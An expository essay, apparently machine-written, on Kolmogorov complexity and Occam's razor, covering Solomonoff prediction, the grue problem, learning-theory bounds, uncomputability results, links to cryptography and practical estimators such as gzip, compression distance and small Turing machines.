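A defender can reply that the weights determine how fast the method learns, and that Solomonoff's weights favour short programs, so it learns simple sources quickly. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable. Infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so sufficiently long programs must get small weights. But someone could still give any finite number of long programs more weight than all the short ones. And learning simple sources quickly is not a reason to think that the actual source is simple.

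Sterkenburg suggested a different defence, which assumes that computability limits people rather than nature. If every prediction method we could design is computable, then M does nearly as well as any of them on every sequence, whatever produced it. Ten years later, in *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) judged this defence unsuccessful too, because M's own predictions are not computable and so M is not a method we could use.

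### Green, grue and the choice of computer

All emeralds examined so far have been green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1955 that they have also all been "grue", a word for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well but predict different colors for the next emerald. The first seems simpler. But if a language has "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen" for the reverse combination, then "green" needs the complicated definition instead.

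Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a Python program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then only ones. The first takes two lines, and the second is longer because it needs a counter. A "gruesome" language, with different basic operations, can make the second program shorter. After ten zeros, a predictor based on Python would favour another zero, while a predictor based on the gruesome language would favour a one.

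Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much the choice of computer can matter. Suppose s is the result of a million coin tosses, and a new computer prints s when its input is a single 0 but otherwise ignores the first bit and behaves like an ordinary universal computer. The new computer is also universal, and its shortest description of any string is at most one bit longer than the ordinary computer's. But it gives s a probability of more than 1/2, while the ordinary computer gives it about 2^(−1,000,000). This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the constant for these two computers is about a million bits.

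Most people would call the second computer unnatural, and Müller tried to make that judgement exact. The ordinary computer needs a million extra bits to imitate the rigged one, which needs only a single bit to imitate the ordinary one. His idea was to have computers imitate each other at random and use how often each one comes up as its weight in an average over all computers. Natural computers should come up often because they are easy to imitate.

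The process never settles down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal computers in which each one almost always imitates the next, and the process can move along this chain without returning. Restricting the process to certain sets of computers gives stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set. The failure of this process is a theorem. Müller also thinks that every similar attempt will fail, but supports this with a symmetry argument rather than a proof. There are always several ways to encode physical objects as strings, and switching between them amounts to renaming the objects.

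Defenders usually reply that the choice of language eventually stops mattering. Any two Solomonoff priors give each other's hypotheses some weight, and with probability 1 their predictions converge as the data accumulate. This does not help with any finite number of emeralds, but Neth is willing to grant that long-run agreement provides a kind of objectivity. Neth objects that this reply conflicts with defenders' answer to the complaint that nobody can compute M. They answer that people can use computable approximations, but these approximations need not converge.

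The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never does better than chance on it. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence, and different predictors can fail on different ones. For example, a predictor that always gives each bit a probability of 1/2 never improves on an endless row of zeros, while another computable predictor can give each zero a probability of 1 from the start, so their predictions never converge. Neth concludes that a method can guarantee convergence or be usable, but not both.

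Neth doubts that a person or a machine can hold beliefs that no physical process could represent or act on. This is an objection to the view that M represents someone's real beliefs and the approximations are only tools for working them out. A better approximation also does not avoid Putnam's argument. According to Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, computable predictors able to learn a very wide range of sequences must themselves be complex, so none of them is both short and fully general.

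The choice of language can do more damage when the predictor also acts. AIXI, an idealised agent introduced by Hutter in 2000, uses a Solomonoff-type prior over possible environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed priors under which it behaves very badly. One makes AIXI follow any computable policy the designer picks, as long as the expected reward does not fall too close to zero. This prior gives a high probability to environments in which departing from the policy ends all reward, so the agent never departs from it and never finds out that the belief is false. A predictor that only observes will eventually get data that corrects it, but an agent may avoid such data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration can reduce the problem. One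 such method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

### The Occam bound

Learning theory has a more practical argument for short hypotheses, which needs neither a universal computer nor a computable world. Suppose that a hypothesis sorts examples into two classes, and that we have tested it on n examples drawn independently from the same source as future ones. Fix a code for hypotheses in which no code word is the beginning of another, and let L be the length in bits of the hypothesis we end up choosing. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

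error on new data ≤ error on the n examples + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For L = 1,000 bits, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.059, so a hypothesis that gets 10% of the examples wrong will almost certainly get no more than 16% of new cases wrong. If L is 100,000 bits, or one bit per example, the term is 0.59 and the guarantee is useless.

The bound follows from limiting the total probability of being misled by any hypothesis. For a single hypothesis chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on the sample by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Searching through many hypotheses gives more chances to find one that only looks good, so we allow each hypothesis a share δ × 2^(−L) of the total risk δ. By Kraft's inequality the shares add up to at most δ, and solving e^(−2nε²) = δ × 2^(−L) for ε gives the square root above. *Learning, Compression,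 and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a bad hypothesis rarely agrees with many independent examples, and that there are few short hypotheses that could do so by chance.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) encodes a decision tree of depth d using 2^d bits for the labels at the ends of its branches and d + 1 bits for its depth. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the allowance for error is about 12 percentage points at depth 5 and 31 at depth 8, so the deeper tree has to fit the sample much better to get the same guarantee.

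The bound holds for any code that we fix before seeing the data. We could give an enormous and ugly hypothesis a one-bit name, and the bound would then favour that hypothesis and be just as valid. The bound also holds when the labels are coin tosses, although no short hypothesis is then likely to fit a large sample well. So it offers no evidence that the world is simple. It does show that a good fit means more when the hypothesis comes from a short list of candidates, for the same reason that a file which shrinks under a code fixed in advance probably did not come from a fair coin.

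Whether short hypotheses fit real data is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, report that many machine learning models find highly compressible solutions on real datasets. This can make the bound informative even for models with many more parameters than data points. The finding is evidence about the datasets people work with, and it supports short codes of the kind those researchers used, but it does not show that any one code is the right measure of simplicity.

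Mingard and colleagues (2025) drew a neural network's parameters at random and found that it mostly computed functions with short descriptions under a standard file-compression method. They considered this qualitatively similar to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg replies that any computable learning method favours descriptions that are short in some code, so it is more useful to ask which data suit the network's particular preference.

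Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, still finds a qualified argument for simplicity, but it applies to classes of hypotheses rather than single ones. One measure of a class's simplicity is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. When this number is small, fewer examples are needed to guarantee that the hypothesis with the lowest error on the sample is nearly the best in the class, although even the best may be poor. A person who wants a strong guarantee should therefore choose the simplest class their prior knowledge allows, and the theory cannot supply that knowledge.

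### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends Occam's razor without claiming that simplicity indicates truth. In *Ockham's Razor, Truth, and Information* (2008), he argues that an investigator who prefers simplicity reaches the truth with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case.

Suppose scientists want to know how many kinds of particle exist. Each kind will appear eventually, but it may take arbitrarily long. One scientist always answers with the number of kinds seen so far. If there are three kinds, this scientist changes the answer three times, from zero to one, then to two, then to three. A second scientist answers two after seeing only one kind. If no new kind appears, the second scientist must eventually switch to one, or they would never reach the truth in a world with only one kind. A second kind may then appear, and the scientist has to return to two. Over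 this period, the second scientist changes the answer twice and the first changes it only once.

The second scientist may also get lucky and have the right answer years earlier. Kelly's argument does not make that improbable, since it assigns no probabilities to the number of kinds. Kelly compares the advice to directions out of a small town. The motorway is the best way to start for nearly every destination, so a local can recommend it without asking where a stranger is going, and the recommendation contains no information about the destination.

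The value of Kelly's argument depends on whether changes of mind matter. They do much more harm when people build further theories on the current answer than when someone only wants the best bet for tomorrow. The argument also depends on the question. It works for counting kinds of particles because evidence can reveal another kind but can never show that there are no more. It favours neither answer to "Green or grue?", because an observation after the critical date would refute one or the other. The argument is therefore narrower than Solomonoff's theory, but it does not require choosing a programming language.

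### When every model is wrong

Most statistical models are simplifications, so a practical defence of MDL has to cover cases where no model in the class is true. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* proves that in such cases the shortest description may not lead to the most useful model in the class, however much data is available. Bayesian methods can fail in the same way.

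A simplified version of their construction shows why. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label from one of infinitely many yes-or-no features. One special feature is wrong 20% of the time. Each ordinary feature is always right on the easy 40% of examples and no better than a coin toss on the hard 60%, so it is wrong 30% of the time. With 1,000 examples, encoding the labels with the special feature takes about 722 bits, because a 20% error rate has an entropy of 0.722 bits per example. But among the first 2^600 or so ordinary features, one will probably match the labels on all 600 hard examples by luck. Naming that feature takes about 600 bits, plus perhaps 20 to mark the length of the name, and the labels then need no more bits. MDL therefore selects the lucky feature, which will be wrong on 30% of new examples.

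More data does not help, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples and there is always another lucky feature further down the list. The class contains a better classifier, but its probability model is false because it treats errors as equally likely on every example, although some examples are easy and others are hard. The Occam bound still holds, but it does not help in choosing the lucky feature, because a 600-bit name is far too long for a sample of 1,000.

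Grünwald later proposed a fix that gives the data less weight. The method minimises L(M) + η L(D|M) instead of L(M) + L(D|M), where the learning rate η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1/2, the special feature in the example takes 361 bits. The perfectly lucky feature still takes about 600, and the feature that best balances luck against a short name takes about 410, so the method now correctly picks the special feature.

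A learning rate that is too low makes a method slow to learn from data. Grünwald's "Safe Bayesian" algorithm therefore tries several rates. For each rate, it predicts each next observation using hypotheses drawn at random in proportion to their current probabilities, and it keeps the rate that gave the best predictions. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen tested the algorithm in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017). They fitted curves to simulated data in which some points had no noise and others had a lot, while the models assumed equal noise everywhere. Standard Bayesian methods chose models that were far too complex, and the repaired version largely avoided this. When the learning rate is below 1, however, the method no longer selects the shortest description of the data.

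## Why Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed

Like Solomonoff's predictor, K is uncomputable. One could try to find K(x) by running every program up to the length of one that quotes x, and noting the shortest that prints x. But some programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, so this method fails. A separate argument shows that no other method can find K(x) for every x either.

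### The first string of complexity at least m

Suppose some program could compute K(x) for every string x. Another program could then go through all strings, shortest first, compute each one's complexity, and print the first one with complexity at least m. Such a string exists for every m, because only finitely many programs are shorter than m bits.

If the calculator for K and the search loop together take 100,000 bits, let m be one million. Stating that number takes about 30 bits, including a mark for where it ends. The search program is then about 100,030 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the calculator cannot exist. The same argument rules out a calculator of any length, because the search program needs at most c + 2 log2 m bits for some constant c, and this is less than m once m is large enough.

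The proof adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell described in 1908 and credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) gives a version about the first binary string that no description shorter than 1,000 bits can identify. The sentence describing this string has 106 characters, or 742 bits at seven bits each, so it seems to identify the string in fewer than 1,000 bits. But "description" is vague. If descriptions have to be programs, the sentence counts as one only if K is computable, which it is not.

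In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) proves a stronger result. If a program never gives a wrong value for K(x), it can give a value for only finitely many strings. If it gave values for infinitely many, we could run it on all strings in parallel and print the first one for which it returned a complexity of at least m, which leads to the same contradiction. A program that is sometimes wrong, however, can be right for infinitely many strings.

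Computing K is exactly as hard as the halting problem. Someone who could solve the halting problem could find K(x) by discarding the programs that never halt and running the rest. Conversely, someone who could compute K could determine which programs of n bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel until a shortest program for every string of 2n bits had finished, which they could recognise because they would know each string's complexity. Suppose this takes t steps. Provided n is not too small, any n-bit program still running after t steps will never halt. If it did halt later, running all programs in parallel for as long as it ran would be enough to find the complexity of every string of 2n bits. Adding a short routine to do this would give a program of little more than n bits that prints a string of complexity at least 2n, which is impossible.

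### Chaitin's theorem

The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but a lower bound needs a proof that no program shorter than that bound prints x. In the early 1970s Chaitin showed that if a program can list the axioms of a formal theory, and those axioms are all true statements about whole numbers, then there is a number N such that nobody can prove K(x) > N in the theory for any string x.

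The proof uses another search. A program can go through all the proofs in the theory until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above n, and then print that string. The program consists of a way to list the axioms, the number n and a fixed routine. If n is larger than the program's length, the printed string has a complexity below n, so the theorem is false. True axioms do not lead to false theorems, so no such proof exists and the search never ends. N is therefore at most the length of the shortest program that lists the axioms, plus a constant.

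By the counting argument, fewer than one in a million strings of N + 21 bits have a complexity of N or less. So K(x) > N is true of nearly all these strings, but it cannot be proved for any of them. Adding axioms helps only if they contain the missing information. For example, we could toss a coin a million times and adopt as an axiom that the result has a complexity above 900,000. This is almost certainly true, but the axiom would have to include all million tosses. An analyst who finds no pattern in a long file can therefore say that a pattern is improbable, given some assumption about the file's source, but cannot prove that there is none.

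Chaitin took the limit N as a measure of a theory's power, arguing that a theory cannot prove a string to be more complex than the theory itself. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that several philosophers and logicians have criticised this reading. Panu Raatikainen mainly objects that N depends heavily on the programming language, and that for any given theory one can choose a language in which N is zero. He seems right that the size of N means little on its own, but every language still has some such limit.

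### Approaching K(x) from above

K(x) can still be approximated. One way is to take every program no longer than one that simply quotes x, run each for t steps, and record the length of the shortest that has printed x. As t increases, the recorded length never increases, and after some finite time it equals K(x). Nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. A test for whether the recorded length was final would make K computable.

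We also cannot compute how long to wait. The Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest running time among halting Turing machines of a given size, grows faster than any computable function. Vitányi notes that for any fixed t and any size of error, the record is still too high by more than that error for infinitely many strings.

K(x) cannot be approximated from below in the same way. Suppose a program computed lower bounds on K(x) for some or all strings x, and these bounds grew without limit. We could then search for a string with a lower bound of at least m and print the first one we found, which gives the same contradiction as before. Every computable lower bound therefore stays below some constant, so computed upper and lower bounds cannot converge on K(x).

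For a string x of n bits, K(x) is roughly n or less, so writing it down takes about log2 n bits, or 20 bits for a million-bit string. For plain complexity, there are strings of every length for which having x is almost no help in finding its complexity, because a program that computes the complexity from x still needs log2 n bits, up to a constant. Péter Gács proved a slightly weaker version of this result, which Bruno Bauwens and Alexander Shen later sharpened.

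Vitányi reports that Bauwens and three colleagues found an algorithm that takes a string x of n bits and produces a list of about n² candidates, at least one of which is a program for x within a constant number of bits of the shortest. For a 1,000-bit string, the list has about a million entries, up to a constant factor, whereas there are 2^1000 strings of that length. No algorithm can guarantee a list that grows more slowly than n². Jason Teutsch showed that lists this accurate can be produced in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of n. But the list does not show which candidate to pick, and some candidates may never halt. Picking one of a million takes only about 20 bits of information, but no algorithm can supply those bits in every case.

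We can also compute an estimate that is probably accurate if we know enough about the source of the data. Data from a source with probabilities P rarely have a K(x) far below −log2 P(x), just as coin tosses rarely compress by many bits. A code that suits the source is therefore unlikely to give a length far above K(x). In 2014 Bloem and colleagues turned this into a general method for a restricted class of sources, and showed that the probability of an error above k bits shrinks exponentially with k. Vitányi points out that they did not work out concrete classes for practical use. The guarantee also fails if the data come from a source outside the assumed class. If we assumed coin tosses, for example, our estimate for a million binary digits of π would be too high by nearly a million bits.

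### Limiting the running time

Limiting how long programs can run avoids the halting problem. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It is computable because one can run every candidate program for t steps and then stop. However, there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, so this search is feasible only for very short programs.

Leonid Levin's version needs no deadline:

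Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p) + log2(number of steps p takes), over all programs p that print x.

In this measure, doubling a program's running time adds one bit, so running for a trillion steps adds about 40 bits. The logarithm is a natural choice because trying all programs of length L for t steps each takes about 2^L × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is L + log2 t. Kt(x) is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search needs to find x.

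Without a time limit on programs, x contains as much information about y as y does about x, up to a small error. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, this symmetry does not hold in general when time is limited. For example, let y be two large primes and x their product. A short program can quickly compute x from y by multiplying the primes. Another short program can compute y from x by trying every possible factor, but it may take far longer than the limit allows.

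### Short programs and secret codes

Whether anyone can compute K^t quickly is a question about cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that fast algorithms almost never find an input that produces a given output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they do, they can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses.

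Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. If the time limit t is long enough to run the generator, K^t of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's program. K^t of a million real coin tosses is almost certainly close to a million bits. A fast algorithm for estimating K^t would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which would break the generator. If one-way functions exist, there is no such algorithm.

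Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass also proved the converse, so one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded complexity is hard to compute on average. "Hard on average" means that every fast algorithm gives a wrong answer on more than a negligible share of inputs. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the equivalence in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* for a version of K^t in which programs can also read a shared string of random bits.

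The argument uses a function that takes a program, runs it for t steps, and returns the program's length and output. If no function is one-way, someone can invert this one for most outputs. Given a string x, they can use this inversion to look for a one-bit program that prints x, then a two-bit program, and so on until they find one. This works for most strings because every string has a program not much longer than itself, so none is too rare among the outputs of random programs.

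### What is known about hardness

All of this is conditional. MINKT is the problem of deciding, for a given x, s and t, whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, since checking a program only means running it. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm solves MINKT would therefore also prove that P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, is different from NP. Whether P differs from NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 settled many problems in theoretical computer science, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) found nothing in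 them that brought this question closer to an answer.

The lack of a hardness proof is more difficult to explain for Kt. Known methods for computing it take exponential time, and researchers proved long ago that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm. As of October 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* still listed as open whether computing Kt is one of those problems.

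NP-hardness is a weaker kind of evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. As of October 2026, nobody knew whether MINKT is NP-hard, but Shuichi Hirahara had proved that a close variant is, using reductions that involve random choices. In this variant, some bits of x are left open, and the program only has to get the others right. A learner faces a similar problem, where the given bits are labelled examples and the open bits are cases not yet seen. So finding the shortest rule that fits a set of examples is NP-hard in general, even with a time limit.

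Results for circuits follow a similar pattern. A small circuit that computes any requested bit of a long string is a compressed description of the string, and the Minimum Circuit Size Problem asks how small such a circuit can be. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) lists several NP-hard variants, including one for circuits with several outputs. Rahul Ilango first showed that the variant with open bits is hard by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, so Ilango's argument no longer shows that the variant is hard. Hirahara's proof for the same variant does not need the hypothesis. For the original problem, Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with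 a Random Oracle* offers what he considers the strongest evidence yet of NP-completeness, a result about circuits that can also look up values in a fixed random table.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, but most people who compress data care about typical cases. For NP as a whole, nobody knows whether problems that are hard in the worst case must also be hard on typical inputs. But for time-bounded complexity, Hirahara showed in 2018 that an algorithm that estimates K^t for most strings, and reports failure on the rest, can be converted into one that works for every string, with some loss of accuracy and a looser time bound. Later work reduced the loss. If this approximation problem were proved NP-hard, then worst-case hardness in NP would imply hardness on typical inputs too.

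Goldberg and colleagues studied a larger class of problems called the polynomial hierarchy, and allowed programs to consult a solver for problems in that class. They proved that, for this class, being easy on typical inputs implies being easy on all inputs if and only if the estimates can be made more precise about the deadline. Estimates that may not distinguish a deadline of t from one of some power of t would have to be improved until the sole remaining confusion is between t and t plus a power of the string's length. They also showed that a large family of standard proof techniques, those that still work when every algorithm has access to the same extra solver, cannot prove that this improvement is possible.

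## Estimating Kolmogorov complexity in practice

A file compressor finds an upper bound on K(x) in a fraction of a second, since the compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe x. Other estimates come from running billions of tiny programs or from neural networks that predict data one symbol at a time. Each method detects only some kinds of pattern.

### Lempel–Ziv compression

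The ZIP, gzip and PNG formats all use a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. When a passage repeats something earlier in the file, the compressor replaces it with a pointer to the earlier copy. In the string abcabcabcabd, for example, the compressor sends a, b and c as they are. The next eight letters match the ones three places before them, so it sends the pointer (3, 8), meaning "go back three places and copy eight letters", and then sends d. The decoder has only three letters when it reaches the pointer, but it copies one letter at a time, so it can copy letters it has just written.

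Suppose a letter takes 8 bits, and a pointer takes 15 bits for the distance and 8 for the length. Each item also needs one bit in front to mark whether it is a letter or a pointer. The four letters then take 36 bits and the pointer 24, for a total of 60 bits instead of 96. Gzip saves more by giving common symbols shorter code words (He, 2026, *tufazip*).

Lempel–Ziv works well on long files with recurring passages, such as text and program code. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, note that with unlimited memory its output approaches the entropy rate of the source (the long-run entropy per symbol), but object that it can do no more than this. Real compressors find repetitions only within a limited window (32,768 bytes for gzip) and cannot find a rule that generates non-repeating data.

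The digits of π are such a case. Repetitions occur in them about as often as in coin tosses. Among 32,768 earlier positions, the longest match for the upcoming binary digits is typically about 15 digits long. A pointer to one of these positions takes 15 bits, and the length of the match takes a few more, so copying saves nothing. A larger window does not help, because doubling it adds about one digit to the longest match and one bit to the pointer.

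Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, considers run-length encoding, a crude method that replaces each run of equal digits with its length and the digit. It turns 1112334 into 31122314, which is one digit longer. It turns 123456 into 111213141516, which is twice as long, although a very short program can generate the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on by counting.

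File compressors also fail on short strings. A gzip file has at least 18 bytes (144 bits) of header and error-checking data, which is more than the entire string abcabcabcabd. According to Zenil, popular compressors stop being useful for strings shorter than about 1,000 bits.

Vitányi defends the use of file compressors by assuming that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as π, and mainly have regularities that a good compressor finds. K(x) is then not much smaller than the compressed length. Zenil considers the second step "a huge leap". The assumption seems reasonable for a novel but less so for the output of a computer simulation, and compressing the file does not test it.

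### Normalised compression distance

Many applications only need to know whether two objects are alike. Rudi Cilibrasi and Vitányi developed a measure for this in *Clustering by Compression* (2005). Let C(x) be the compressed length of x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The normalised compression distance is

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two texts compress to 40 and 50 kilobytes separately. If they have nothing in common, they compress to about 90 kilobytes together, and the distance between them is (90 − 40)/50 = 1. If they share enough words and phrases to compress to 60 kilobytes together, the distance is (60 − 40)/50 = 0.4. Two copies of the same text should have a distance close to 0. The formula is based on an ideal distance that uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of compressed length and would reflect every similarity a program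 could exploit. With an ordinary compressor, the distance mostly reflects shared passages.

Since the method needs no knowledge of the subject, people have applied it to genomes, languages and music. In *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used it with gzip to sort news articles by topic. They compared each new article with all the labelled ones and took its label from the nearest neighbours. On AG News, a standard collection with four topics, they reported 93.7% accuracy, against 94.4% for BERT, a neural network with over 100 million parameters.

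That result was too high. Ken Schutte, a programmer who examined the code, found that it used the two nearest articles and counted the answer as correct if either label was right. Correcting this lowered the accuracy on a collection of Kirundi news from about 90% to about 86%. The AG News figure comes from the same procedure and is presumably too high as well. Even so, a file compressor with no prior training on the language does far better than guessing.

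The normalized compression distance can also be badly wrong because the compressor's window is limited. Suppose we use gzip to compare a file of 100,000 random bytes with itself. When gzip reaches the second copy, the matching part of the first is 100,000 bytes back and outside the window, so gzip compresses neither copy. The distance is therefore about 1, as if the files were unrelated. With 10,000 random bytes, the first copy is still within the window. A gzip pointer can copy up to 258 bytes, so about 39 pointers describe the second copy, and the distance is close to 0.01. Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega (2005) analysed this effect in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* and advised users to make sure that both objects fit into the compressor's window together.

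On very short strings the error goes the other way. Two unrelated strings of 12 random bytes take about 32 bytes each in gzip format, of which 20 are overhead. Compressed together, they take about 44 bytes, because the overhead occurs only once. The distance is (44 − 32)/32, or about 0.4, so the unrelated strings look fairly similar.

### Counting the outputs of small machines

Short strings need a different method, and Leonid Levin's coding theorem provides one. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits prints exactly x and halts. The theorem states that K(x) and −log2 m(x) differ by at most a constant. A string that random programs print often must therefore have a short program, so counting outputs gives an estimate of K without a search for the shortest program.

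Nobody can run every program, but one can run every very small Turing machine. In the coding theorem method, Zenil and colleagues start each machine on a blank tape, discard those that do not halt, and count how often each string comes out. The estimate is

CTM(x) = −log2 (number of machines that print x / number of machines that halt).

If one in a thousand halting machines prints x, the estimate is about 10 bits.

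There are about 3.7 billion machines with two symbols and four states, excluding trivial ones, and running them took four hours. Mathematicians have proved that a four-state machine still running after 107 steps will never halt, so it is possible to tell which of these machines halt. Zenil and colleagues also ran 9.7 trillion five-state machines, which took 450 days of computing time, and stopped any machine still running after 500 steps. The exact limit for five states was unknown until a 2024 proof established that it is 47,176,870 steps, so the cut-off discarded some machines that would have halted.

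The loss is probably small, because machines that halt usually do so quickly. In *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2012) studied machines that move around a grid instead of along a tape. In a sample of 33 billion, only 23 machines halted after more than 1,000 steps, and the slowest of these took 1,483. The full run produced about a million different black-and-white patterns, each with its own complexity estimate.

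This method can distinguish strings that compression would rate as equally random. For example, 001010110101 and 001101011010 have nearly maximal entropy, but many small machines print them, so their estimated complexity is low.

Each additional state multiplies the number of machines by a factor of thousands, so the table of estimates ends at short strings. The block decomposition method extends it to longer ones. It cuts x into blocks that are in the table and adds up

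BDM(x) = the sum of CTM(b) + log2 n(b) over all different blocks b,

where n(b) is the number of times b occurs. A repeated block costs its full estimate only once, plus a few bits for the count.

Zenil and colleagues estimate the complexity of an 18-bit string of alternating 0s and 1s by sliding a 12-bit window along it one bit at a time. The window shows 010101010101 at four of its seven positions and 101010101010 at the other three. Each block has an estimated complexity of 26.99 bits, to which the method adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. The total is 26.99 + 26.99 + 2 + 1.58, or about 57.6 bits, over three times the length of the string. Part of the excess comes from the overlap between windows, which Zenil and colleagues acknowledge causes systematic overestimates.

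Blocks that do not overlap cause a different error, because the sum ignores their order. If a million coin tosses are cut into 12-bit blocks, there are only 4,096 different blocks, and each occurs about 20 times. Even if every block had an estimate of 40 bits, the sum would be 4,096 × (40 + 4.3), or about 180,000 bits. The complexity of the string is almost certainly close to a million bits, most of which comes from the order of the blocks. The sum can therefore be much too low for a long random string, although Zenil describes the method as giving a "candidate upper bound". The upper bound that Zenil and colleagues prove adds a term for the number of ways to arrange the blocks, and in this example that term is far larger than the sum.

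The method is supposed to do better than compressors on π. Zenil reports that segments of π score below the maximum and that their scores tend to decrease. But scores for coin tosses also fall below the maximum as the string grows, because blocks begin to repeat by chance, so a decrease alone is not a sign that the method has found the pattern in π.

### The dispute over the constant

Vitányi's main objection is to the size of the constant in the coding theorem. The constant has to include a description of the machine that the proof uses to decode a complicated code. Vitányi expects it to be much larger than 100 bits, whereas the published experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits. With an unknown error of over 100 bits, an estimate of a 20-bit quantity gives no information about the quantity's size. He concludes that the method is only suggestive and that nobody can prove its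 values correct.

Vitányi also questions whether the computer behind the experiments is suitable. Not every universal machine satisfies the invariance theorem. His example is a machine that accepts only programs written out twice in a row. It can still compute anything an ordinary universal machine can, but every complexity doubles, so the difference between the two machines' complexities grows without limit.

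Zenil concedes most of these points in his reply. He writes that the methods do not show that K is computable, that the reference machine is suitable, or that the constant is under control. He defends them as a way to investigate these questions by experiment, and argues that file compressors also have a constant, which their users seldom mention. He also considers it unfair to criticise the method for covering only short strings, since it was designed for strings that compressors cannot handle.

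Zenil's best evidence is that the order of the estimates is stable. Strings that one set of small machines prints often also tend to be printed often by larger machines or different kinds of machine. This surprised Chaitin, who wrote that most reasonable formalisms give consistent measures for short strings. In another test, Zenil compared the estimates with the number of rules in the smallest machine that prints each string. The average estimate rises steadily from 2.5 bits for one rule to 37.6 bits for ten. This is a good check on the coding theorem within one family of machines, but it cannot show how the estimates relate to program lengths in Python or any other language.

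Zenil and colleagues also compared their estimates with file compression. Because the strings were too short to compress separately, they joined strings with similar estimates into longer files. Files made from strings with low estimates compressed better. This supports the ranking where both methods apply, but their method is supposed to improve on compression where the two disagree, and agreement with a compressor cannot confirm that.

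Vitányi is right that the estimates are unreliable as measures of information in bits. A stable ranking is enough for some purposes, such as a psychology experiment on which sequences of 12 coin tosses people find random. But choosing between models by adding up code lengths requires accurate values, because an error of 100 bits can reverse the result.

### Prediction loss as a code length

Neural networks that predict text are also compressors. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. With the ideal code for these probabilities, the whole text takes

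L(x) = −Σ log2 p(x_t | all tokens before x_t) bits.

Language models learn to minimise the average negative log probability of the tokens in their training text, which researchers call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, notes that training therefore directly optimises a model's ability to encode that text in few bits. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss on "I really like chocolate" is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". Because the logarithms are natural, a loss of 1 means 1.44 bits per token.

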